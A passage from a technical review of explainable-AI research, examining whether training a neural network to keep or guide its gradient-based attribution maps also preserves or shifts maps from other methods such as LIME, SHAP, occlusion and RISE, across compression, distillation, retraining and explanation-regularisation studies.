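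Other agreements depend on the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows that integrated gradients, gradient times the difference from the baseline, and a common form of SHAP are identical for a linear classifier, but not once a ReLU layer is added. According to *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), Shapley values equal integrated gradients averaged over baselines as long as terms above second order are negligible. The two methods differ on the third-order function $x_1^2x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds of the output and $x_2$ one third, while the Shapley values are one half each. Garreau and Mardaoui found that image LIME resembles integrated gradients summed over each region if the model is sufficiently smooth.

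### Eight methods and their neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods all approximate the model with a linear function, which gives a common account of why they agree or disagree. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs on which they make the approximation, and in whether the linear function has to match the model's outputs or its gradients.

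| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |
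| LIME | Random masks, mostly weighted towards the full input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The account assumes a zero baseline for the methods that scale or mask the input. It leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear approximation to the whole model. The theorem is informative only if the model is nonlinear. Its proof constructs the bad neighbourhood around a single badly approximated input, which may not be the neighbourhood used by any existing attribution method.

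Han and colleagues also compared maps of 100 test inputs for networks trained on tabular life-expectancy and home-credit data. SmoothGrad and the input gradient gave similar maps. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were closer to LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion than to the other gradient-based methods. Guiding integrated gradients might therefore preserve SHAP or occlusion maps better than guiding the plain input gradient.

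Part of this grouping reflects only a difference in scale. For a linear model with weights $w$, the methods that add noise return $w_i$, while those that scale or mask the input return $w_ix_i$. Because the input is known, preserving the first map also preserves the second. So even when two methods give very different maps for the same model, training on one may still preserve the other. The framework does not cover Grad-CAM, so these results do not link it to occlusion or SHAP.

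## Does preserving a gradient map also preserve the maps of other methods?

Two models can have identical gradient maps and very different occlusion scores, but the examples that prove this are artificial. The mismatch may be smaller in networks trained on real photographs. Park and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained compressed networks to preserve a gradient-based map, then checked the maps of three other methods.

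### How compression changes attribution maps

Compression makes a network small enough to run on a device such as a wearable health monitor. Developers usually check only whether the compressed network still predicts well. Many different functions make the same predictions, so the network can pass this check while using different evidence than the original. Park and colleagues suggest that limited capacity leads it to rely on shortcuts. They did not test this explanation directly, but they measured how the maps changed.

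They started with a VGG16 network trained on PASCAL VOC 2012 and compressed it in three ways. For distillation, they used narrower networks with a half, a quarter or an eighth of the channels. Unstructured pruning removed the smallest weights in 16 rounds, with more training after each round, until 97% were gone. Structured pruning removed 70% of the channels at once.

They scored the maps on 1,449 images with outlines of the objects. Pointing accuracy is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the outline. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random pixel inside the outline scores higher than a random pixel outside it. Each network's scores cover only the images it classified correctly.

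All three kinds of compression lowered both scores for all four attribution methods in the study, AUC by about 2 to 10 points and pointing accuracy by 4 to 13 points. The compressed networks also classified less accurately, which might by itself explain the worse maps. A test on ImageNet makes this less likely. Removing 60% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 73.37% to 73.31%, but the AUC of the Grad-CAM maps fell from 81.6% to 76.0%.

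Newer results on compression are mixed. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that light pruning made input-gradient and integrated-gradients maps more concentrated, but that background noise returned at about 50% pruning. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), insertion and deletion scores held up even when network weights were stored in four bits each. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that, in medical image classifiers, the pruning method mattered most. Removing the smallest weights left the maps faithful until a sudden collapse at high pruning rates, while removing random weights made them unfaithful almost immediately.

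These three studies measured faithfulness, which is how well a map agrees with the model it explains. If a compressed network relies on different evidence than the original network did, and its new maps describe that evidence perfectly, the maps are faithful but compression has not preserved them.

### Matching the large network's map

Park and colleagues added an explanation loss to the training that follows compression. Let $M_t$ be the Grad-CAM map of the large network at its last convolutional layer, and $M_s$ the map of the small one. The loss is

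$$\beta\,\left\| \frac{M_s}{\|M_s\|_2} - \frac{M_t}{\|M_t\|_2} \right\|_2 ,$$

where $\beta$ sets its weight. Dividing each map by its own length means that the loss preserves the pattern of the scores but not their size. A small network whose scores are all half as large as the original's has a loss of zero. To save computation, the loss covers only the class that the large network ranks highest, so it leaves the maps for all other classes free to change.

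They compared three versions. Activation matching replaces Grad-CAM with the sum of the squared activations over all channels, which uses no gradient and is the same for every class. Grad-CAM matching uses the formula above. The stochastic version drops random channels from the Grad-CAM sum at each step, to keep the small network from imitating one map superficially. The table gives the results for the smallest distilled network, which has an eighth of the channels. Similarity is the cosine similarity between this network's Grad-CAM map and the large network's, where 1 means the same pattern.

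| Training | F1 score | AUC | Pointing accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 78.4% | 88.8% | 80.2% | 1 |
| Plain distillation | 52.5% | 78.7% | 67.3% | 0.563 |
| Activation matching | 58.9% | 82.0% | 78.5% | 0.652 |
| Grad-CAM matching | 60.7% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 0.813 |
| Stochastic Grad-CAM matching | 61.4% | 88.1% | 79.1% | 0.842 |

The last similarity is probably a misprint. For maps of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The distances that Park and colleagues report for the other distilled networks fit this rule, up to a common scale factor, but the distance for this network implies a similarity of about 0.81.

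Grad-CAM matching clearly preserved the Grad-CAM map, and the small network also classified better. The better classification does not explain the better maps, because plain distillation into the network with a quarter of the channels gave the highest F1 score of any small network in the table (62.5%) but an AUC of only 80.6% and a pointing accuracy of 68.9%.

Matching also worked after pruning. In the network that had lost 97% of its weights, the stochastic version raised the similarity from 0.790 to 0.920. After structured pruning, Grad-CAM matching raised pointing accuracy from 75.3% to 81.7%, above the large network's 80.2%. Because a pruned network can score higher than the original, pointing accuracy cannot by itself measure how well the maps were preserved.

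Activation matching is a small transfer test, because the researchers used it to guide one map and then measured another. In the smallest network, it recovered 87% of Grad-CAM's lost pointing accuracy but only 32% of its lost AUC, and it closed only about a fifth of the similarity gap. In the heavily pruned network, it closed half of the similarity gap, possibly because a pruned network starts from the large network's own weights, while a distilled one starts from random weights. But activation matching did not reliably help even after pruning. On ImageNet, with 90% of the weights removed, it lowered the similarity slightly, from 0.925 to 0.919.

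### Three methods outside the loss

The main evidence on unguided methods concerns Excitation Backprop, LRP and relative attributing propagation (RAP), another method that passes relevance backwards through the network. Park and colleagues applied all three to the smallest distilled network, with and without stochastic Grad-CAM matching. They published the scores but not the share of the loss that matching regained, which is

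$$\frac{\text{score with matching} - \text{score with plain distillation}}{\text{score of the large network} - \text{score with plain distillation}} .$$

For LRP, plain distillation lowered the AUC by 5.69 points and matching restored 2.86 of them, or 50%.

| AUC | Large network | Plain distillation | With matching | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (guided) | 88.79% | 78.74% | 88.06% | 93% |
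| Excitation Backprop | 84.14% | 76.31% | 82.31% | 77% |
| RAP | 84.54% | 80.85% | 83.53% | 73% |
| LRP | 85.29% | 79.60% | 82.46% | 50% |

| Pointing accuracy | Large network | Plain distillation | With matching | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (guided) | 80.21% | 67.26% | 79.12% | 92% |
| LRP | 65.48% | 53.43% | 64.08% | 88% |
| RAP | 69.49% | 56.87% | 65.66% | 70% |
| Excitation Backprop | 74.80% | 66.31% | 71.24% | 58% |

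Guiding Grad-CAM improved the maps of all three other methods on both measures. Grad-CAM itself regained the largest share of its lost score each time, but the order of the other three reversed. LRP came last by AUC but almost equalled Grad-CAM by pointing accuracy, while Excitation Backprop fell from second to last. The figures therefore do not show which of the three benefits most. The shares are also sensitive to small errors. RAP lost only 3.69 points of AUC, so a one-point change in the matched network's score would move RAP's share by 27 percentage points, and the paper does not report variation between runs.

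Part of the improvement may come from better classification. Doubling the width of the plainly distilled network raised its F1 score by 10 points and its Grad-CAM AUC by 1.9 points. Matching raised the F1 score by 9 points and the LRP AUC by 2.9 points. Park and colleagues do not report LRP scores for a network that classifies equally well without matching, so we can't tell how much of the 2.9 points comes from including the map in the loss.

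More fundamentally, both measures compare a map with the outline of an object, not with the large network's map. Suppose an image has four regions and the object fills the first two. The large network's map is $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and the small network's is $(0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0)$. Both maps have perfect AUC and pointing accuracy, but their cosine similarity is only 0.22 because the networks rely on different parts of the object. The measures can also fall when the maps stay similar. In the ImageNet test with 60% of the weights removed, the AUC fell by more than five points, although the Grad-CAM maps still had a similarity of 0.975 to the originals.

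Attribution methods often produce different maps for the same model and input. Park and colleagues' argument that the improvement would carry over to other methods is therefore too strong. They reasoned that Grad-CAM shows the regions that decide the prediction, so any other method that finds those regions must produce a similar map.

A narrower explanation comes from the network's structure. All three unguided methods pass relevance through the last convolutional layer, where the loss acts. If the layers above have no biases, the simplest form of LRP gives each activation in that layer a relevance equal to the activation times its gradient. Grad-CAM combines the same activations with averaged gradients. A loss that fixes the Grad-CAM map therefore constrains the quantities that LRP propagates from that layer down to the pixels.

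This explanation does not extend to occlusion, LIME, SHAP or RISE, because these methods use only the network's outputs on masked images, and Park and colleagues never applied their loss to such images. The three unguided methods are all propagation-rule methods, though readers could easily mistake them for perturbation-based ones because Park and colleagues call them non-differentiable.

One experiment in the paper removes pixels but doesn't produce a perturbation map. The researchers deleted the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest from the training images and trained a new classifier on what remained. A larger drop in its F1 score meant that the deleted pixels had been more useful. The maps of a distilled network trained with matching did almost as well on this test as the large network's maps. This supports the quality of the guided map but doesn't show what maps occlusion would produce.

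### Later attempts to preserve gradient maps

In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) also train a small network to match a large one's outputs and maps. Their loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two maps for the class the large network predicts. They use Grad-CAM for ordinary networks and the built-in explanations for B-cos networks.

One of their tests separates copying from general improvement. The large networks were two B-cos models that Rao and colleagues had guided with boxes around the objects. One put 75.7% of its attribution inside the boxes, but its maps covered the boxes poorly, with an overlap score of 21.3%. Plain distillation gave a small network with 60.1% inside the boxes and an overlap of 31.6%. With map matching, the share rose to 71.1% and the overlap fell to 24.8%. The small network thus took on both the strength and the weakness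 of the large one's maps, which better classification alone would not explain. Both scores measure the guided map, so they don't show whether the maps of other methods are preserved.

The same paper has indirect evidence about behaviour on altered inputs. On Waterbirds-100, the researchers distilled a network that had learned to rely on the bird, then tested the small networks on birds against the wrong background. Across four types of small network, Grad-CAM matching raised the share of images on which the small and large networks predicted the same class by 9 to 12 percentage points, to between 64% and 69%. Changing the background is a crude perturbation, so this result gives some reason to expect closer perturbation maps. But the evidence is weak, because the networks still disagreed on about a third of the images, and two models can predict the same class while their scores respond very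 differently to masking.

Grad-CAM matching helped less with ordinary images and plenty of data. When the small network trained on all of ImageNet, agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%, compared with a rise from 55.5% to 61.7% when it trained on 50 images per class.

A model can also lose its old maps without compression, by learning something new. Networks trained on one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, and a common remedy is to keep a few old images and train on them again. In *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020) also store the attribution map of each kept image. During later tasks, their loss penalises the absolute difference between the network's current map and the stored one.

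Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three gradient-based maps on bird photographs. The network first learned 100 species, then another 100 in ten groups of ten, with five training images for each new species. Grad-CAM gave 2 to 3 percentage points higher accuracy than input gradients or SmoothGrad. It also needed far less storage, since its map has only 7 by 7 values and takes up 196 bytes, while a pixel-level map takes up a third as much memory as the image. The comparison measured how well each map protects accuracy, not whether a network that keeps its Grad-CAM maps also keeps its input gradients. The researchers excluded perturbation-based methods because they believed that only gradient-based maps are differentiable.

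Even the guided map was only partly stable. After all 11 tasks, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the bird in 54.0% of cases with simple replay of old images and 58.5% with the stored maps. Learning later tasks lowered this rate on earlier tasks by 17.4 points without the stored maps and by 15.6 points with them. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added stored maps to TOPIC, a stronger method, the final rate rose from 72.7% to 74.2%, but the drop on earlier tasks grew from 0.9 to 2.1 points.

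In language models, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AD-KD*, distilled a BERT model with 110 million weights into one with 66 million. Their loss matches integrated gradients, but with a single step along the path by default. In their formula, that step falls on the input itself, so the score of each embedding dimension is

$$(e_{ij} - e'_{ij})\,\frac{\partial F(\mathbf{E})}{\partial e_{ij}} ,$$

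where $e_{ij}$ is dimension $j$ of the vector for word $i$, $e'_{ij}$ is the same dimension of a padding symbol, and $F(\mathbf{E})$ is the probability of a class. The score of a word is the length of its vector of scores, so it has no sign. Two models can match perfectly even if a word supports a class in one and counts against it in the other.

Across eight language tasks, the average score on held-out data was 81.6 with plain distillation, 83.4 with map matching and 84.1 for the large model. Training with map matching took 1.2 to 3 times as long as plain distillation. On two of the tasks, Wu and colleagues also measured how far the two models' maps differed. Changing the weight of the explanation loss affected this difference similarly on training and held-out examples, so the match was not limited to the training texts. They measured only the type of map used in the loss, and they mention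 occlusion for future work with models whose weights are unavailable. *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) applies a related method to image classifiers.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model to keep its gradient maps and then compared its LIME, SHAP, RISE or occlusion maps with those of the original model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes LIME and KernelSHAP scores while removing attention layers from language models, but it studies the effects of pruning and compares the scores with human annotations to see whether they remain plausible.

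### How maps drift when a model is retrained

Some studies of retraining compare gradient and perturbation maps on the same pair of models, which provides another kind of evidence. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) considers a person who is refused a loan, learns that low income was the main reason, and works to raise it. If the bank retrains its model in the meantime, income may no longer matter much.

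Meyer and colleagues trained small networks on tabular data, changed the data slightly, and trained again from the same random starting weights. For loan data with 23 columns, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They compared the five highest-scoring features of the old and new models for each test input.

| Attribution method | Share of top five features kept, with the same sign | Inputs with all five kept |
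|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 55% | 1% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% |
| KernelSHAP | 70% | 9% |

The SmoothGrad maps hardly changed, while the LIME and KernelSHAP maps of the same models changed a lot. A stable gradient-based map does not guarantee stable perturbation maps. The real difference is probably smaller than the table shows, because LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples and can produce different maps even for an unchanged model. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of LIME's instability to the number of samples.

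Their theory concerns input gradients. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights before and after retraining, then

$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{L}\,d}{\gamma}} + C ,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two datasets, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how sensitive the first model is to its input, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, and $C$ is a constant that they expect to be small. The change in the input gradients is at most the change in the weights times a factor that grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. Stronger weight decay and smoother activation functions should therefore keep gradients steady. The proof assumes that training always finds a single best solution, which is not true of deep networks in general, so the result is a guide to what to try.

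The researchers tested both remedies on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization. The old model was trained only on data from before 2012, and the new one on data from all years. The table gives the share of top features that both models shared with the same sign. The softplus networks used a weight decay of 0.001.

| Network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
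| ReLU, no weight decay | 63% | 94% | 59% | 52% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 64% | 94% | 59% | 56% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 73% | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 72% | 95% | 65% | 61% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 77% | 95% | 69% | 65% |

Every change that made input gradients more stable also made LIME and KernelSHAP more stable. With strong weight decay, all three improved by 10 to 15 percentage points, and test accuracy hardly changed. This is the best available sign that gradient maps and perturbation maps can be kept stable together. It also fits the theory for nearly linear models, in which small second derivatives link the two kinds of map.

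However, this experiment did not involve matching any maps. Weight decay and softplus simplify the whole model, including its behaviour far from the training examples. A loss that matches gradients only at the training examples is not designed to do this, so it may stabilise the gradients there while LIME and SHAP explanations still change. Stronger regularisation of XGBoost, a popular program for building decision-tree models, made SHAP explanations more stable but had no consistent effect on LIME, although both methods are perturbation-based.

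The distance between maps can also fall simply because the gradients shrink, even if their rankings still differ. Weight decay has this shrinking effect. When Meyer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.01, the average distance between the old and new input gradients fell from 0.295 to 0.003, but the agreement on top features rose only from 63% to 73%.

Two newer papers propose ways to measure drift. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) subtract the occlusion scores of an old model from those of a new one, using the same baseline value and class for both. They compared 45 pairs of classical models, such as decision forests. Changing the search algorithm of a nearest-neighbour classifier left the ten highest-scoring features identical, as expected, since both algorithms find the same neighbours. Allowing deeper trees in a model of breast cancer data caused the largest shift in relative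 importance. The method needs only the two models' outputs, so it would work equally well on a network trained to keep its gradient maps.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, score stability from 0 to 1 as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where the drift $\Delta$ is the average distance between a model's maps before and after a small change, such as retraining with a different random seed. They report that gradient-based and Shapley-based methods are often unstable. A drift of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, but multiplying all attribution values by ten would raise an ordinary distance to 2.5 and lower the score to 0.29. The maps of two methods therefore need to be put on a common scale before their stability scores are compared. A method that returned the same map for every model would receive a perfect score, so the score has to be read alongside a test of faithfulness,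 as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge.

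## Does guiding gradient maps change what other methods show?

Park and colleagues trained a small network to keep a large network's gradient map. Other researchers use an explanation loss to change a map, usually by moving it towards evidence that people marked. Some then compute the new model's maps with attribution methods that were not used in training. If a model has really stopped using the background of its photographs, occlusion and LIME should show this as clearly as gradients do.

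### Six methods on one image benchmark

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the most direct test. Each of their images shows a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10, and the network has to name the clothing. Because they pasted in the clothing themselves, they know exactly which pixels belong to it. A shortcut, which is either a corner patch, the background or a colour cast, matches the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set keeps that rate, and in the other the shortcut is random. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

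The training losses come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for models that answer questions about pictures. Two of them act on the attribution map. If $\xi$ is the map of absolute input gradients, scaled to sum to 1, and $e$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, they are

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_i \xi_i\,(1 - e_i), \qquad L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{\xi \cdot e}{\|\xi\|\,\|e\|} .$$

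The invariance loss penalises attribution outside the object, and the alignment loss also penalises maps that don't match the object's shape. The other two losses use the same masks to alter the images and contain no attribution map. The sufficiency loss trains the network on the object alone, and the uncertainty loss trains it to give all classes the same probability when the object is covered.

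Dembinsky and colleagues then explained the trained networks with input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Their main measure is importance mass, the share of absolute attribution that falls on the object. The map losses raised it by up to 14 percentage points on average. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients behaved much like the input gradient, but the gains for occlusion, LIME and SHAP were weaker and less consistent. The results for the transformer supported the same conclusion.

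A gain was almost guaranteed for the input gradient. Its map sums to 1, so its importance mass equals $1 - L_{\text{inv}}$, except that training explains the correct class and evaluation explains the predicted one. The loss does not include the other five methods' scores, so their gains are better evidence.

Importance mass also puts the perturbation-based methods at a disadvantage. A 12 by 12 pixel occlusion square covers 14% of a CIFAR-10-sized image. If a square or superpixel straddles the edge of the object, some of its attribution lands on the background, whatever the network relies on. LIME and SHAP scores also contain sampling noise, and because the measure adds up absolute scores, noise on the background counts as attribution there. Part of the gap between the families may therefore come from the measure.

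Earlier work had already shown that training with one gradient map can change other gradient-based maps. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo used input gradients to find a network's least important features, masked them, and trained the network to give the same output as before masking. For film reviews, they tested the maps by deleting the highest-ranked words and measuring how far the class probability fell, with a larger drop indicating a better map. After this training, the drop grew from 0.200 to 0.240 for input gradients, from 0.265 to 0.306 for integrated gradients, and from 0.198 to 0.256 for SmoothGrad. However, several gradient-based maps of a transformer for time series became worse.

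### Maps and behaviour on the same benchmark

The map losses improved accuracy on images with random shortcuts far less than the edited images did. Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance without any attribution map, by testing each network on the object alone and on the shortcut alone. The difference between the two accuracies indicates which one the network relies on more.

The sufficiency loss clearly moved the ResNet towards the object when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly predictive background. The map losses produced smaller and less systematic shifts. However, they raised importance mass the most, while the sufficiency loss raised it only modestly. None of the losses worked when the shortcut was a tint over the whole image, since masking the background leaves the tint on the object.

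A further test checks whether each map describes its own network. It replaces pixels with the average colour, 5% at a time, once starting with the highest-ranked pixels and once with the lowest-ranked. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the prediction has not changed by step $i$ of $n$ when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first, and 0 otherwise. Let $L_i$ be the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. The fidelity score is the sum of $L_i - M_i$ over all steps, with each difference weighted by $\big(1 - \tfrac{i-1}{n}\big)^3$ so that early steps count most. A higher score is better. For LIME and SHAP maps, the test replaces one superpixel at a time instead.

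Fidelity often fell when the network improved. When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, the sufficiency loss increased accuracy and reliance on the object, but fidelity dropped for all six methods. When a corner patch matched the class equally often, combining the four losses improved accuracy, reliance on the object and importance mass, but fidelity dropped again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training increased the maps' focus on the object more than the network's reliance on it.

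That may be right, but a network that relies on a patch is also unusually easy to explain. Its evidence is all in one small square, so a good map highlights that square, and removing it immediately changes the prediction. A network that uses the whole garment will keep its prediction until more of the image is removed, which can lower the score even if its map is correct.

The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each loss by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. This also made the map gains smaller than they could have been. Choosing the strength by importance mass instead gave more consistent gains, but the map losses still did better.

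### Guiding attention in a text classifier

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found a clearer case where the effect of guiding one map did not transfer to others. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer for long texts, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An explanation loss guided one of three maps (attention in the last layer, attention rollout, or gradient times input) towards the words that convey the sentiment. They also computed ALTI and DecompX, two maps not used in training, which trace layer by layer how much each word contributes to the network's internal vectors.

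In an ordinary weighted loss, training can leave the explanation term high if lowering it would hurt classification. The researchers therefore also trained under a strict constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b .$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss they could reach when they trained on nothing else.

The table shows how plausible each map is on held-out film reviews, measured as the probability, in per cent, that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. A random ranking would score 50. The last column is the average F1 score on four other review collections.

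| Guided map | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | F1, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| Gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 90.4 |
| Attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
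| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Gradient times input, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 82.0 |

Guiding attention more than doubled the plausibility of the attention map. Plausibility did not change for rollout, gradient times input or DecompX, and it rose a little for ALTI. Ferreira and colleagues compared the layers and found that only the last one had changed.

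A transformer can do this because its first layers mix information from different words. Suppose a review has two words, and the first layer copies the content of word 2 into the position of word 1. If the last layer then attends only to position 1, its attention map attributes the output entirely to word 1, although the output depends on word 2. Rollout also includes the first layer's attention, so it attributes part of the output to word 2.

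The ordinary loss barely changed rollout or gradient times input even when it guided them directly, so those rows do not show that guidance fails to transfer. The researchers had chosen the loss weight by classification performance, which favoured a weak explanation loss.

The strict constraint did change these two maps, and the others changed by different amounts. Strict rollout guidance raised DecompX from 58.5 to 76.9. Strict guidance of gradient times input raised that map by about 31 points but DecompX by only 3. Transfer was also weaker on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, where strict rollout guidance raised gradient times input from 51.5 to 58.8.

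Both constraints lowered classification scores, and the gradient version did so unevenly. On one set of film reviews, its average F1 score over 15 runs was 75.8%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On the other reviews, the best average came from guiding last-layer attention with the ordinary loss. That guidance had hardly changed any other map, so more reliance on the marked words does not explain the gain. Ferreira and colleagues observe that guided models were less often among the runs that generalised badly.

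The experiment shows that one map can change without the others, but it included no occlusion, LIME or SHAP maps, so it does not show how perturbation maps respond to gradient guidance.

### From gradients to RISE, and back

Chen and colleagues explained every model with RISE, a perturbation-based method that none of the training losses used. Besides their own region search, they trained with an input-gradient penalty, a penalty on Grad-CAM attribution outside the object, and a loss that matches the Grad-CAM map to the object mask. For the two transformers, they replaced Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP, a similar gradient-based method.

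The table shows how often, in per cent, the attribution overlapped the object on Saliency-Bench, averaged over three runs. "CAM" stands for Grad-CAM or Grad-ECLIP.

| Training | CLIP, RISE | CLIP, CAM | ViT, RISE | ViT, CAM | ResNet-101, RISE | ResNet-101, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.0 | 33.5 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 25.3 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 32.2 | 44.3 | 48.3 |
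| CAM penalty | 25.3 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 29.8 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| CAM matched to the mask | 24.3 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 | 48.9 |
| Region search | 25.3 | 32.9 | 42.0 | 35.6 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The gradient-guided losses raised the RISE score in eight of nine cases, by 2.2 points on average over all nine. On ResNet-101, the two CAM losses raised the CAM score by 10 to 11 points but the RISE score by less than 2. This difference resembles the gap that Dembinsky and colleagues found between gradient-based and perturbation-based maps.

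The ViT does not fit that pattern. The CAM losses did not improve the map they guided, whose score varied by 11 points between runs, but the RISE score still rose by 5 to 6 points. A better guided map therefore cannot explain that gain. On CLIP, hardly anything changed.

In the opposite direction, the region search, which works with masked images, transferred at least as well. It raised RISE's score by 3.7 points on average and CAM's score on ResNet-101 by 11 points. Chen and colleagues report improvements in five of the six combinations of model and unguided map, and a small decline for Grad-ECLIP on CLIP.

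These differences are all small. The RISE scores are averages of whole percentages, so each run may have used as few as 100 test images. In the ResNet-101 results, every guided version was also about 14 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning, and a network that recognises more objects may rely on them more often for that reason alone. The two controls that only edited the background reached the same accuracy, so their RISE scores would have shown how much of the gain comes from better recognition. The comparison leaves them out.

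### Which map to guide

Dembinsky and colleagues guided the plain input gradient because Ying and colleagues had found it the best choice, though the differences were small. In the *VisFIS* experiments, a separate program detects the objects in a picture, and the model receives one vector per object. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions, this gives 15 features instead of thousands of pixels, which makes perturbation-based guides computationally feasible.

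Ying and colleagues tried leave-one-out, which occludes one object at a time, and keep-one-in, which masks everything except one object. They also trained through KernelSHAP, using the same kind of matrix formula that makes LIME differentiable. To save time, they scored only a few objects per picture at each step.

With the alignment loss alone, the best accuracy for each guide was 71.8% for expected gradients, 71.2% for SHAP and keep-one-in, 71.1% for leave-one-out and 71.0% for the input gradient. More computation per map made almost no difference. In the full method, which adds the other losses, the input gradient had the highest accuracy at 72.6%, compared with 72.4% for expected gradients and 71.9% for keep-one-in.

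Keep-one-in gave the most faithful maps on this dataset, doing best in tests that keep or remove the highest-ranked objects, but it came last of the three guides in the full method. SHAP did badly in those tests, even with 1,000 model runs per map, but matched keep-one-in as a guide.

These experiments also test whether the effect of guiding gradients carries over to perturbation-based explanations, although Ying and colleagues did not present them that way. They guided expected gradients in the alignment loss, then measured plausibility as the rank correlation between keep-one-in scores and human scores. The accuracy figures in the table come from test questions with a different mix of question types from the training set.

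| Training | Accuracy | Plausibility of keep-one-in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.6% | 0.36 |
| Full method, guided by input gradients | 43.8% | 0.23 |

Adding alignment to the sufficiency loss more than doubled the plausibility of a perturbation map that was not part of the loss. This setting favours transfer because it has only 15 features and both methods use the same baseline, a vector of minus ones. A loss on expected gradients therefore trains the model along the path between that baseline and the input, while a loss on input gradients acts only at the input.

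The full method was the most accurate, yet its keep-one-in maps were less plausible than those of the ordinary model. Ying and colleagues compared plausibility with accuracy across four million individual predictions. Among the most faithful maps, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility made almost no difference to accuracy.

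Ying and colleagues also tested what each map loss contributes by replacing the human scores with random ones in one loss at a time. Accuracy on the shifted questions fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the sufficiency loss used random scores, and to 39.6% when the alignment loss did. The invariance loss, which penalises attribution on irrelevant objects, worked just as well in this experiment when those objects were chosen at random, with an accuracy of 44.2%.

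They also tried the masking procedure of Ismail and colleagues on these questions and evaluated it with keep-one-in. Keeping only the highest-ranked objects lowered the model's confidence by 34.7 points on average under ordinary training, but raised it by 7.1 points after the masking procedure. Removing the highest-ranked objects lowered confidence by 47.6 points under ordinary training, but by only 21.2 points after the procedure. Training on masked inputs makes a model less sensitive to missing features, so results improved on the first of these standard faithfulness tests and worsened on the second.

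### Training two methods to agree

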